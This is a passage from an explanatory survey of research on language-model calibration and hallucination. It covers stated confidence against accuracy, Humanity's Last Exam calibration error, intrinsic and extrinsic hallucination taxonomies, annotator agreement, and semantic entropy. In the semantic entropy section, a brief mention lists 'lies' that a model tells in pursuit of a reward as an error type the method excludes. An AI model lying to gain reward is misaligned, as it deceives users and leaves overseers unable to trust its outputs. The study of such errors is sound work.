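*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a similar contrast between two leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in the 90–100% confidence range, where its stated confidence was about 98% and its accuracy about 82%. In the same range, Claude Fable 5's average stated confidence was 94.5% and its accuracy 94.8%. When the relevant evidence was buried, Fable's accuracy in this range fell to 89%, while its confidence was still 93.5%.

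Confidence estimates can be far too high and still be useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62% and never fell below 50%, but it solved only nine conjectures, about 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 from stating 50% every time, yet its AUROC was 0.71. A mathematician could sensibly use these estimates to decide which conjecture to try first, though the AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes.

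It is unclear whether longer reasoning improves stated confidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at the high one. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident. But the models in that study judged how confident experts were in statements about climate and health, which is a different skill from judging one's own answers. Access to search helped them far more than extra reasoning, with 89% accuracy compared with 49% for the reasoning models without search.

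The bunching that Xiong and colleagues saw in 2023 persists in some reasoning models. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that these models stated the same few confidence values for right and wrong answers, even after training for calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that this happens because reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model produces. A model that nearly always writes 95% has few chances to learn that 60% would have scored better. The paper proposes fine-tuning the model to use a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins.

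### Humanity's Last Exam

The most widely available calibration figures for recent models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Models state a confidence from 0 to 100% with each answer. The test reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares over all answers and takes the square root. Squaring gives large gaps more weight than they have in ECE, so the two measures aren't interchangeable.

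The first four rows below come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which describes the test. The others come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a Wikipedia article with Scale AI's figures as of May 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% |
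| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% |

By November 2026, the most accurate model with a published calibration error on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had 54.8% accuracy and a 39% calibration error. The runner-up had 46.5% accuracy but a calibration error of only 20%.

Some of this progress may have nothing to do with self-knowledge. A model that claims 92% confidence on every question will have a calibration error of about 89% if it gets 3% right, and about 37% if it gets 55% right. The leader's figures are compatible with claiming 92% every time. The runner-up's aren't, because a model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than its calibration error, which puts the runner-up's average confidence at about 67% at most. Lower down the leaderboard, accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences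 in calibration error, since two models that get 20% to 22% of the questions right have errors of 34% and 72%.

The test is also unusually likely to reveal overconfidence. Its creators kept questions that leading models had failed, so earlier models' confidence was bound to look worse than on ordinary questions. Wrong reference answers add to the problem, because a model that is confident in the right answer gets marked as confidently wrong. An earlier version of *Humanity's Last Exam* cites an investigation by the research organization FutureHouse, which suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. These subjects make up about 18% of the test, so such errors would affect at most about 5% of all the questions, which is too few to explain a calibration error of 40% or 50%.

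Scale Labs treats high calibration error combined with low accuracy as strong evidence of hallucination, by which it apparently means confident wrong answers. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that gives every answer with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are false, and 100% if they are all right.

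## How Ji et al. divide hallucinations, and how later taxonomies changed the division

An older approach to hallucination ignores confidence and compares the output with a source, such as the article that a model has to summarize. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, applied it to tasks ranging from summarization to translation. (Later papers often date the survey to 2023.) They define hallucination as generated text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source, and divide it into two types:

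- An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. For example, an article says that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary gives the year as 2021.
- An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source can neither support nor contradict. For example, an article says that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started, and the summary says that China has started them. The article doesn't mention China.

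A grader who has the article can assign these labels without finding out whether China had in fact started trials.

### Faithful or factual

Faithfulness means agreement with the source, and factuality means agreement with the world. An answer can have either one without the other. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) imagine a model reading a passage that gives Google's founding year as 2001. If the model answers "1998", the correct year, it is factual but unfaithful. If it answers "2001", it is faithful but wrong.

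Hajji and colleagues use this example to argue against dividing errors into faithfulness and factuality, because they think the division treats every correct answer as faithful. Ji and colleagues' definitions don't have this flaw, since faithfulness depends only on the passage. The actual problem is that papers use the two words differently. Ji and colleagues mention work that takes the source as the "fact", which makes factuality the same as faithfulness.

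### Where the division came from

Ji and colleagues took their categories from earlier research, including *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a study of news summaries. Maynez and colleagues collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four from computer systems and one from the BBC's journalists. Three trained annotators marked any words in each summary that the article didn't support and labeled them intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three gave the same label to at least one word.

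| Source of the summaries | With intrinsic hallucinations | With extrinsic hallucinations | With either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen, an older design | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| BertS2S, the best of the four systems | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

By this count, the journalists hallucinated slightly more often than the best system. Their summaries were the opening sentences of the articles, which often included true background that the rest of the article left out. Good journalism can therefore have a high rate of extrinsic hallucination.

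Maynez and colleagues also defined the two types differently. For them, an intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the article, whether or not the article contradicts the result, and an extrinsic one brings in material from elsewhere. Suppose an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president, but never says that he holds it. If the summary calls him "President Obama", Maynez and colleagues count this as intrinsic, because it combines two things from the article in a way the article doesn't support. By the 2022 definition it is extrinsic, because the article doesn't contradict it. Ji and colleagues say they follow the earlier categories, so a reader can easily miss the change.

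### Unsupported but true

An extrinsic hallucination may be correct and may even improve a summary. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of an article about "Mr Juncker". The summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is true and helps a reader who doesn't know who he is.

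They checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries by BART, a 2019 model, using the same collection of BBC articles as Maynez and colleagues:

| Label | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Extrinsic and true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Extrinsic and false or unconfirmed | 421 | 14.8% |
| Intrinsic | 55 | 1.9% |

About half of the extrinsic items were true. The real share may be higher, because Cao and colleagues counted an item as non-factual if they found no evidence either way.

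Maynez and colleagues had found far fewer true hallucinations than Cao and colleagues. Only about 11% of BertS2S's hallucinated summaries were judged true by all three annotators. BART was a newer model, but the studies also differed in what they counted. Maynez and colleagues judged each summary as a whole, so a single false detail made it false. One system in their study wrote about "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" and the "2016" London mayoral election. The article gave neither the year nor that name. The year is right, but there was no such MP. Cao and colleagues' method would count the year as a true hallucination, which is lost when the whole summary is judged false.

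Ji and colleagues acknowledge that extrinsic hallucinations can be true and useful, but say that most researchers still treat them with caution because nobody can check them against the source. That caution makes sense when summarizing a patient's medical record, where a plausible addition could be dangerous, but in a news summary it may mean penalizing a model for explaining who Mr Juncker is.

A hallucination can also be harmful because it is true. Ji and colleagues count it as hallucination when a model reproduces a real person's phone number from its training data, because the number isn't in the source.

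### Severity, confidence and cause

The two labels also don't distinguish errors by how much harm they might do. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter (2025) describes a system that summarizes a doctor's conversation with a patient. A false statement that the patient was vomiting may lead to the wrong treatment, while a false statement that the patient's wife was vomiting will probably do less harm.

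Researchers can record severity separately, as *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) did for 100 unsupported statements that models produced while simplifying texts. About half of the statements inserted new information, and 94% of those insertions were severe, meaning that they introduced a new idea. But this definition of severity is based on how much the text changed, so Reiter's example of a vomiting wife might well count as severe.

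The label "intrinsic", like "incorrect", doesn't show whether the model hedged. Kim and colleagues use "hallucination" only for confident incorrect answers.

A model's probabilities can recover some of the information the label loses. For each item in a summary, Cao and colleagues calculated one probability from a model that saw only the rest of the summary and another from a model that also saw the article. They expected the article to barely raise the probability of a false item. A simple classifier that used both probabilities and whether the item appeared in the article distinguished factual from non-factual items with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for a baseline that used only word overlap.

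Two extrinsic hallucinations can look alike but have different causes and need different remedies. WikiBio, a dataset for training models to write short biographies, pairs the information box of a Wikipedia page with the page's first sentence. Ji and colleagues cite a finding that 62% of these sentences contain information that isn't in the box, so a model trained on them learns to add unsupported details. Random sampling during generation can also introduce such details. Cleaner training data would help with the errors learned from WikiBio but might do little about those caused by sampling.

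### When there is no source

A summary has an obvious source, but a chatbot often gets only a question. Ji and colleagues wrote that research on question answering had no standard definition of hallucination yet and mainly concerned intrinsic hallucination, with world knowledge as the source. In one of their examples, a model describes the Dow Jones Industrial Average as an index of 30 major US stock indexes, when it actually tracks the shares of 30 companies. They label this error intrinsic because it contradicts world knowledge.

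Ji was also the second author of *HalluLens* (Bang et al., 2025), which defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and an intrinsic one as output that is inconsistent with the input. The answer about the Dow Jones, which was intrinsic under the earlier definitions, is extrinsic under these, because the question supplies no document to contradict and the training data almost certainly describe the index correctly.

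The usage began to shift before then. For *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023), Yang, Sun and Wan asked ChatGPT to write short encyclopedia articles without source text. They wrote that hallucinations in such models were mostly extrinsic. They also noted that recent papers used "hallucination" only for false or unverifiable statements, which excludes useful additions like Mr Juncker's title. By 2025, Hajji and colleagues credited Ji and colleagues with the definition based on training data, though the 2022 survey doesn't contain it.

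This makes published rates hard to compare. Suppose one paper reports that 80% of a chatbot's hallucinations are intrinsic and another reports that 80% are extrinsic. If the chatbot answered without documents, both papers may be describing the same mistakes.

Rates also differ for other reasons. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 hallucinated statements in news summaries by the better models in their study and found that 83% were intrinsic. Extrinsic hallucinations were far more common in the 2020 study, probably partly because its systems had learned from BBC summaries full of outside information. Of the 17 extrinsic statements in the newer sample, 11 came from one small model.

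### Three later schemes

| Scheme | What it compares the output with | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, 2022 | The source, or world knowledge for question answering | Intrinsic, extrinsic |
| Huang and colleagues, 2023 | Real-world facts, or the instructions, the context and the model's own reasoning | Factuality, faithfulness |
| *HalluLens*, 2025 | The input, or the training data | Intrinsic, extrinsic |
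| *HALoGEN*, 2025 | World knowledge or the source to find an error, then the training data to sort it | Types A, B and C |

Huang and colleagues designed their division for chatbots, which handle open-ended requests as well as fixed tasks. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), a factuality hallucination contradicts a known fact or fabricates something. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with the user's instructions, the context or the model's own reasoning. According to *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024), this division merges two formerly separate types, conflicts with the input and conflicts with the context, and adds logical inconsistency.

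The Dow Jones answer now has an unambiguous label, because it contradicts a known fact. But the faithfulness category has become very broad. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a one-sentence summary and gets a paragraph. The output counts as a hallucination even though every statement in it may be true and supported by the source. Most people would instead say that the model hadn't followed instructions.

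Bang and colleagues object that the 2023 division confuses hallucination with being wrong. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By late 2024 this was false, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer. But the answer agreed with the training data, so they don't call it a hallucination. In their reverse case, a model has to answer from a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If the model says "Paris", it is right about the world but has hallucinated.

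The distinction helps developers choose a fix. They can correct an outdated answer by supplying newer information, but a model that invents a host city needs training in when to decline to answer. In either case, a user who asks where the latest Olympics took place gets a false answer.

Comparing answers with the training data is also difficult in practice, because many companies don't disclose their data. Bang and colleagues work around this by assuming that most advanced models were trained on Wikipedia and by asking about things that don't exist, such as an invented bookstore in Hong Kong. They generate new questions for every test so that models can't memorize them. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) covers both of the newer categories by combining these tests with RAGTruth, a dataset that marks hallucinated words in answers based on retrieved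 documents.

Bang and colleagues add that a statement isn't a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. This seems too generous, since a large collection of web pages will contain support for many popular falsehoods. *HALoGEN* treats such cases as a separate kind of hallucination. It sorts errors by what the training data contain:

- Type A: the correct fact is in the data.
- Type B: a false fact is in the data, or a true one that misleads out of context.
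- Type C: neither is there.

The type of hallucination varied by task. When models wrote programs that used nonexistent Python packages, 38% to 72% of the invented names, depending on the model, appeared in large public text collections. Some were names of private modules or packages no longer in use, so Ravichander and colleagues count them as Type B. When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the correct one was commonly in the data, which makes the error Type A. When they described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely occurred in the same document, so there was little sign of Type B.

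These categories can overlap. If the training data include both accurate reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and false claims on conspiracy websites that he was born in Kenya, the answer "Kenya" is both Type A and Type B. Under the rule in *HalluLens*, it might not count as a hallucination. Finding a statement in the data doesn't prove that the model learned it there. Ravichander and colleagues traced packages invented by several models, but only OLMo's training data were public, so they searched substitute text collections for the others. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

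Sorting errors can still help in choosing a detector. Hajji and colleagues tested six small open models. Methods based on repeated sampling worked well for extrinsic hallucinations, in the 2025 sense, but generally failed on intrinsic ones, perhaps because a model can repeat the same misreading in every sample. A method based on the model's attention to the input worked better for intrinsic hallucinations.

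### How far annotators agree

If two careful people often disagree about a label, small differences between models mean little. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction for chance matters when one label is common. If two people label statements at random, each choosing "supported" 90% of the time, they will agree about 82% of the time, but their kappa will be about zero.

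| Study | What people labeled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Items in news summaries, four labels | Kappa of 0.81 between annotators |
| Yang and colleagues | Whole passages, factual or non-factual | Kappa of 0.77 between annotators, 0.85 with the researchers on test examples |
| Ravichander and colleagues | Single statements or refusals, checked against automatic labels | 91% for summaries, 92% for simplified texts, 83% for historical events |

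The kappas are high, but the annotators had unusually favorable conditions. Cao and colleagues used two of the paper's authors and three graduate students as annotators, and asked them only about names, dates and similar items, which are easier to check than an argument or an implication. Yang and colleagues gave ten candidates a qualifying test and hired the three who passed. The percentages in the last row measure agreement between people and a program, and aren't corrected for chance.

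Cao and colleagues' agreement figure is also little evidence of how well annotators could tell intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. Only about 2% of their items were intrinsic, so annotators could have disagreed about all of them without lowering overall agreement by more than about two percentage points. Before Ravichander and colleagues sorted hallucinated statements into the two types, they discarded any statement when it was unclear whether the source supported it. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but leaves out some of the hardest cases.

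### Gaps, overlaps and different tasks

The 2022 definition includes nonsensical text, but neither of its two types clearly covers it, because a string of meaningless words makes no claim that could contradict the source or add to it. Omissions are a more practical problem, because a summary of a drug leaflet may leave out the most important warning without containing any unsupported statements.

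The types can also overlap. In one of the survey's examples, the Chinese source sentence means that Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday, and the translation reads "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore." Ji and colleagues call this intrinsic. The translation does contradict the source if "Jerry" is a mistranslation of "Michael", but if Jerry is someone else, the source contains nothing about him and the error is extrinsic. The definitions in *HalluLens* overlap too. *HalluLens* counts text that the input doesn't support as intrinsic, but it also describes extrinsic hallucinations as text that the input neither supports nor refutes, so the sentence about vaccine trials in China could fit both.

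Adding categories can fill some of the gaps, but it doesn't settle what to compare the output with. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) sorts the errors of an Arabic language model into 22 subtypes under five main types, one of which is for nonsensical or irrelevant responses. It labels passages within a response, so one answer can be marked for both a wrong name and an invented source. Factual contradictions made up 58.9% of the labeled errors, and nonsensical or irrelevant responses made up 1.5%.

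Papers still differ on whether a true statement can be a hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes hallucination as plausible but nonfactual content, which excludes true statements. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) includes true statements that no example in the training data supports. Taken literally, its formula would count a correct conclusion that a model had drawn by combining two documents, if neither supported it alone. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* gives "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" a third meaning, using "intrinsic" for causes related to the model and "extrinsic" for causes related to knowledge.

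One reply is that different tasks need different definitions. Ji and colleagues point out that researchers tolerate very little hallucination in summaries but more in casual conversation, where a chatbot also has to be engaging. The source also varies by task, and may be an article, a table of basketball scores or the earlier part of a conversation.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) tries to keep this flexibility within a single definition. It asks researchers to state three things before they call anything a hallucination: the reference world the output should describe, the inputs the model can see, and a policy for conflicts between sources. In the Olympics example, "Paris" is a hallucination if the document overrides everything else, while "Mars" is one if real-world facts take priority. Researchers can't use the definition to decide which policy is right for a given product,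 but it would show when two papers seem to disagree only because they use different policies.

### The word itself

In computer vision, "hallucination" was at first a positive term for techniques that add plausible detail to an image, for example to sharpen a blurry photograph. Ji and colleagues defend its later use for errors in text by comparing these errors with hallucinations in psychology, which are unreal perceptions that feel real. Hallucinated text likewise reads naturally and seems to rest on something real, so people may not notice the errors.

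Critics object to the term "hallucination" because a language model doesn't perceive anything. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) reports that Smith et al. (2023) prefer "confabulation", a medical term for false memories that a patient relates without meaning to deceive. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a philosophical objection that a model generates text without regard to whether it is true, which is different from misperceiving the truth. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) found no consistent definition of the term across research fields and discusses "fact fabrication" as a less loaded alternative.

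The critics are right that "hallucination" is a poor metaphor, but renaming it wouldn't help an annotator decide whether "European Commission President" is an error. Researchers have since given "confabulation" conflicting technical meanings as well.

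## Grouping answers by meaning with semantic entropy

A grader needs the source to decide whether a statement contradicts it, and a chatbot's user often has no source. Semantic entropy requires neither a source nor a reference answer. It measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning, on the assumption that a model without the relevant knowledge will give different answers each time. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced the method in *Semantic Uncertainty*. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested it more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*.

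### From wordings to meanings

Entropy is low when one possibility has nearly all the probability, and high when many possibilities share it evenly. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France outputs "Paris" with a probability of 50%, "It's Paris" with 40% and "London" with 10%. If each wording counts separately, the entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the same as if the second answer were "Rome". If the two Paris answers count as one, the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

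The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten.
2. Compare each new answer with one member of every existing group. A second language model judges whether each answer entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. If the entailment holds in both directions, the new answer joins the group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and calculate the entropy over the groups.

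The entailment model takes the question as input along with the answers, because "Paris" implies "Paris is the capital of France" only as an answer to "What is the capital of France?"

Some companies don't release token probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues added a discrete version that uses each group's share of the samples. If ten samples form groups of 5, 3 and 2, the entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats.

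Ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Ten identical answers give 0, whether they are right or wrong.

The 2023 formula weights every group equally, however few samples it contains, and would give 1.17 for the same three shares. Raw scores from the two papers therefore aren't interchangeable.

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of base models from 2022. For the 30-billion-parameter version, semantic entropy separated right from wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.83. Ten samples contained 1.9 different meanings on average when the model answered correctly and 3.9 when it didn't. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, so the number of meanings held most of the useful information. On questions about a supplied passage, entropy had a larger advantage over counting, scoring 0.77 to 0.66. Ten samples split 9–1 or 5–5 both count as two meanings,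 but their entropies are 0.33 and 0.69.

### Arbitrary errors

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only some hallucinations, which they call confabulations. These are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may sometimes give the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. (Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for errors that persist.)

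They exclude three kinds of error that may look the same to a user:

- consistent mistakes learned from bad training data, such as common misconceptions
- "lies" that a model tells in pursuit of a reward
- systematic failures of reasoning or generalization.

The main experiment tested six open chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and simple math. For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and calculated the entropy from them, using GPT-3.5 to judge entailment. They also sampled one answer at temperature 0.1, and GPT-4 graded that answer as right or wrong.

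| Method | Average AUROC over 30 model–dataset pairs |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with solved examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

The result stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The trained classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in newer models.

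These figures measure how well each method predicts mistakes of any kind, and nobody labeled which mistakes were arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations must be a major category of error, since a method designed for them beat methods that can also detect other errors. Their argument is plausible but indirect, and an AUROC can't show what share of the mistakes were arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues also withheld the passages that accompany some questions, partly to induce confabulations, so arbitrary errors may be less common when a model has documents to work from.

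Longer texts need extra steps, because two biographies can differ in which facts they mention without disagreeing. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer, then answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over the six questions. This average detected false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

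### Confidence in one answer

Semantic entropy gives each question a single score. If the samples form groups of 5, 3 and 2, the score is 1.03 whether the user sees an answer from the largest group or the smallest. *Generating with Confidence* (Zhen Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) therefore separates uncertainty, which belongs to the question, from confidence, which belongs to one answer. It also replaces the groups with a graded similarity between each pair of answers.

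Their similarity score is the probability of entailment, averaged over both directions. In the simplest of their measures, the confidence in an answer is its average similarity to all the samples, including itself. The uncertainty of the question is 1 minus the average of these confidences.

This helps with a failure reported in the *Nature* paper. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The date entails the year, but not the reverse, so the answers went into separate groups and the method wrongly predicted a confabulation. Suppose a model gives those two answers and "1999", and the entailment model makes no mistakes. The similarity between the date and the correct year is then (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

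| Answer | Samples out of 10 | Confidence from group share | Confidence from graded similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 1998 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1999 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1998 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

With hard groups, the correct but less precise "1998" ranks below the wrong "1999". Graded similarity ranks "1998" above "1999" and lowers the question's uncertainty from 0.62 to 0.52.

Another measure estimates the number of meanings, which need not be a whole number. Its estimate was slightly more than two for ten answers to a question about Pink Floyd, and almost six for ten answers about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier.

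Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and three models with 13 billion parameters. For the original LLaMA, keeping only the half of the trivia questions with the lowest uncertainty raised accuracy from 62% to about 90%. Averaged over different cutoffs, accuracy was 85.3% with graded similarity and 79.2% with semantic entropy. For Llama 2, semantic entropy was slightly better, at 94.0% against 93.1%. But graded similarity has the practical advantage of not needing the model's token probabilities.

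The definition of similarity mattered more than the formula applied to it. One alternative definition counted answers as similar if they didn't contradict each other. When asked why a plague in ancient Athens was so devastating, a model produced "a large flock of birds", "Soldiers returning from battle" and the fragment "because they were". These don't contradict each other, so the set got a low uncertainty score even though most of the answers were useless.

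### Mistakes in the grouping

Suppose one model splits its answers evenly between Vänern and Vättern, and another between Vänern and the Pacific Ocean. Both get a semantic entropy of 0.69, although the first has at least narrowed the answer down to large Swedish lakes. Graded similarity will probably not help much, because entailment doesn't measure how close two wrong answers are. For example, "1998" is closer to "1999" than to "1850" but entails neither.

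The groups also depend on the entailment model, whose errors raise the entropy when they split answers with the same meaning and lower it when they merge answers with different meanings. Kuhn and colleagues checked their model against human labels for 300 generated answers and found it 92.7% accurate on trivia and 95.5% on questions about a passage.

The order of the samples can also affect the grouping. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. "1998" then matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", which don't match each other. Because the algorithm compares a new answer with only one member of each group, the three answers form one group if "1998" comes first and two groups if it comes last.

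### Questions with several right answers

Semantic entropy has the same problem as agreement scores when a question has several right answers. If a model splits its probability equally among N right answers, its semantic entropy is ln N, even though it makes no mistakes.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured how much this matters. They had GPT-5 rewrite existing questions to make 539 sets of three related questions, and people checked the results. The first question in each set had a single answer. The second accepted any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third left out a necessary detail, and only a request for clarification counted as correct.

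They tested 16 uncertainty measures on GPT-4.1 and four open models from 2024 and 2025. The score in the table shows how much accuracy improves when a system rejects its most uncertain answers. Random rejection scores 0 and ideal rejection scores 1.

| Method | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single-answer and ambiguous questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
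| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 measures did worse outside the single-answer setting. Correct responses looked uncertain when a question had several valid answers. Wrong responses to ambiguous questions often looked certain, because the models hardly ever asked for clarification and instead picked one interpretation and answered it consistently. Semantic entropy may therefore be high when a model's answers are correct and low when it has misunderstood the question. The study didn't include reasoning models, which may handle ambiguity differently.

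### Separating missing knowledge from ambiguity

Researchers don't agree on which kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the errors it detects to a lack of knowledge, which would make the uncertainty epistemic, but they say their analysis doesn't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) treats semantic entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Both positions are understandable, because semantic entropy measures the spread of one model's answers, and either kind of uncertainty can cause that spread.

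One way to separate ambiguity in a question from a model's lack of knowledge is to rewrite the question in several clearer forms and compare the answers. Lin and colleagues give the example of the Philadelphia Eagles' latest Super Bowl win, as of 2023. Both "2017" and "2018" are defensible, because the team won the game in February 2018, at the end of the 2017 season. Suppose a model gives each answer half the time, so the entropy is 0.69. If it always says "2017" when asked for the season and "2018" when asked for the calendar year, the entropy within each version is 0, and the whole 0.69 comes from ambiguity. If its answers to both versions are still evenly split, clarifying the question hasn't reduced the entropy, and the model probably doesn't know the answer.

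This separation works only if the answers reflect the different readings. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the ambiguous question "Who won the championship in 2024?" as an example. A model with information about only one team might name that team for every sport, which would hide the ambiguity. Random variation between answers could exaggerate the ambiguity. The paper argues that answers are either redundant or misleading as evidence of ambiguity, and proposes measuring the spread of plausible interpretations directly, before the model answers. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), which deals with medical questions, objects that generating and answering several versions of a question takes too long for real-time use.

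Other researchers try to identify the source of uncertainty without rewriting the question. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* passes the conflicting answers to a second model, which classifies the cause of the conflict as an unclear question, missing knowledge, or both. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds a signal for ambiguity to the usual uncertainty scores, and this helps predict errors. Its models have to learn that signal from questions labeled for ambiguity, which may not exist for every subject.

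Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a test that needs no labels. They showed a model a prompt with one of its own candidate continuations, then repeated the prompt. They expected a model that lacked a fact to copy the continuation as if it were new information, and a model facing an open-ended prompt to still spread its probability over several continuations. The test predicted a larger model's confidence better than chance, but only for single tokens.

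A deeper criticism is that the two-way split doesn't suit language models. Aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, yet a user can remove an ambiguity by answering one question. Goloburda and colleagues make this point, citing a 2025 position paper by Kirchhof et al. They use three categories instead because each calls for a different response. A system that lacks knowledge should search or abstain, one with an ambiguous question should ask for clarification, and one with several valid answers can give any of them.

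### Calibration over meanings

Semantic entropy isn't a probability, so researchers can't directly check whether a score of 1.03 is calibrated. They can check the calibration of the measure Nakkiran and colleagues used, which is the largest group's share of the samples, but that measure doesn't reflect how the other samples are distributed. If ten samples form groups of 5, 3 and 2, the confidence is 50%. It is also 50% if they form one group of 5 and five single answers, although the entropy is 1.03 in the first case and 1.50 in the second.

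Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. On short answers, small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

Chat models were often overconfident, and a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B suggests that the type of training matters. The base version and one fine-tuned on example conversations were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, was much worse. The training for the first two versions minimizes log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, but training on preferences doesn't. This fits the explanation Nakkiran and colleagues propose, but the comparison covers only one family of small models.

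Base models that used chain of thought on math problems were underconfident. Suppose a model reaches the right number in 60% of its samples, and the rest are spread over many wrong numbers. Its most common answer will almost always be right, but its confidence will be only about 60%. Chat models that used chain of thought were also underconfident on grade-school problems, but overconfident on harder ones.

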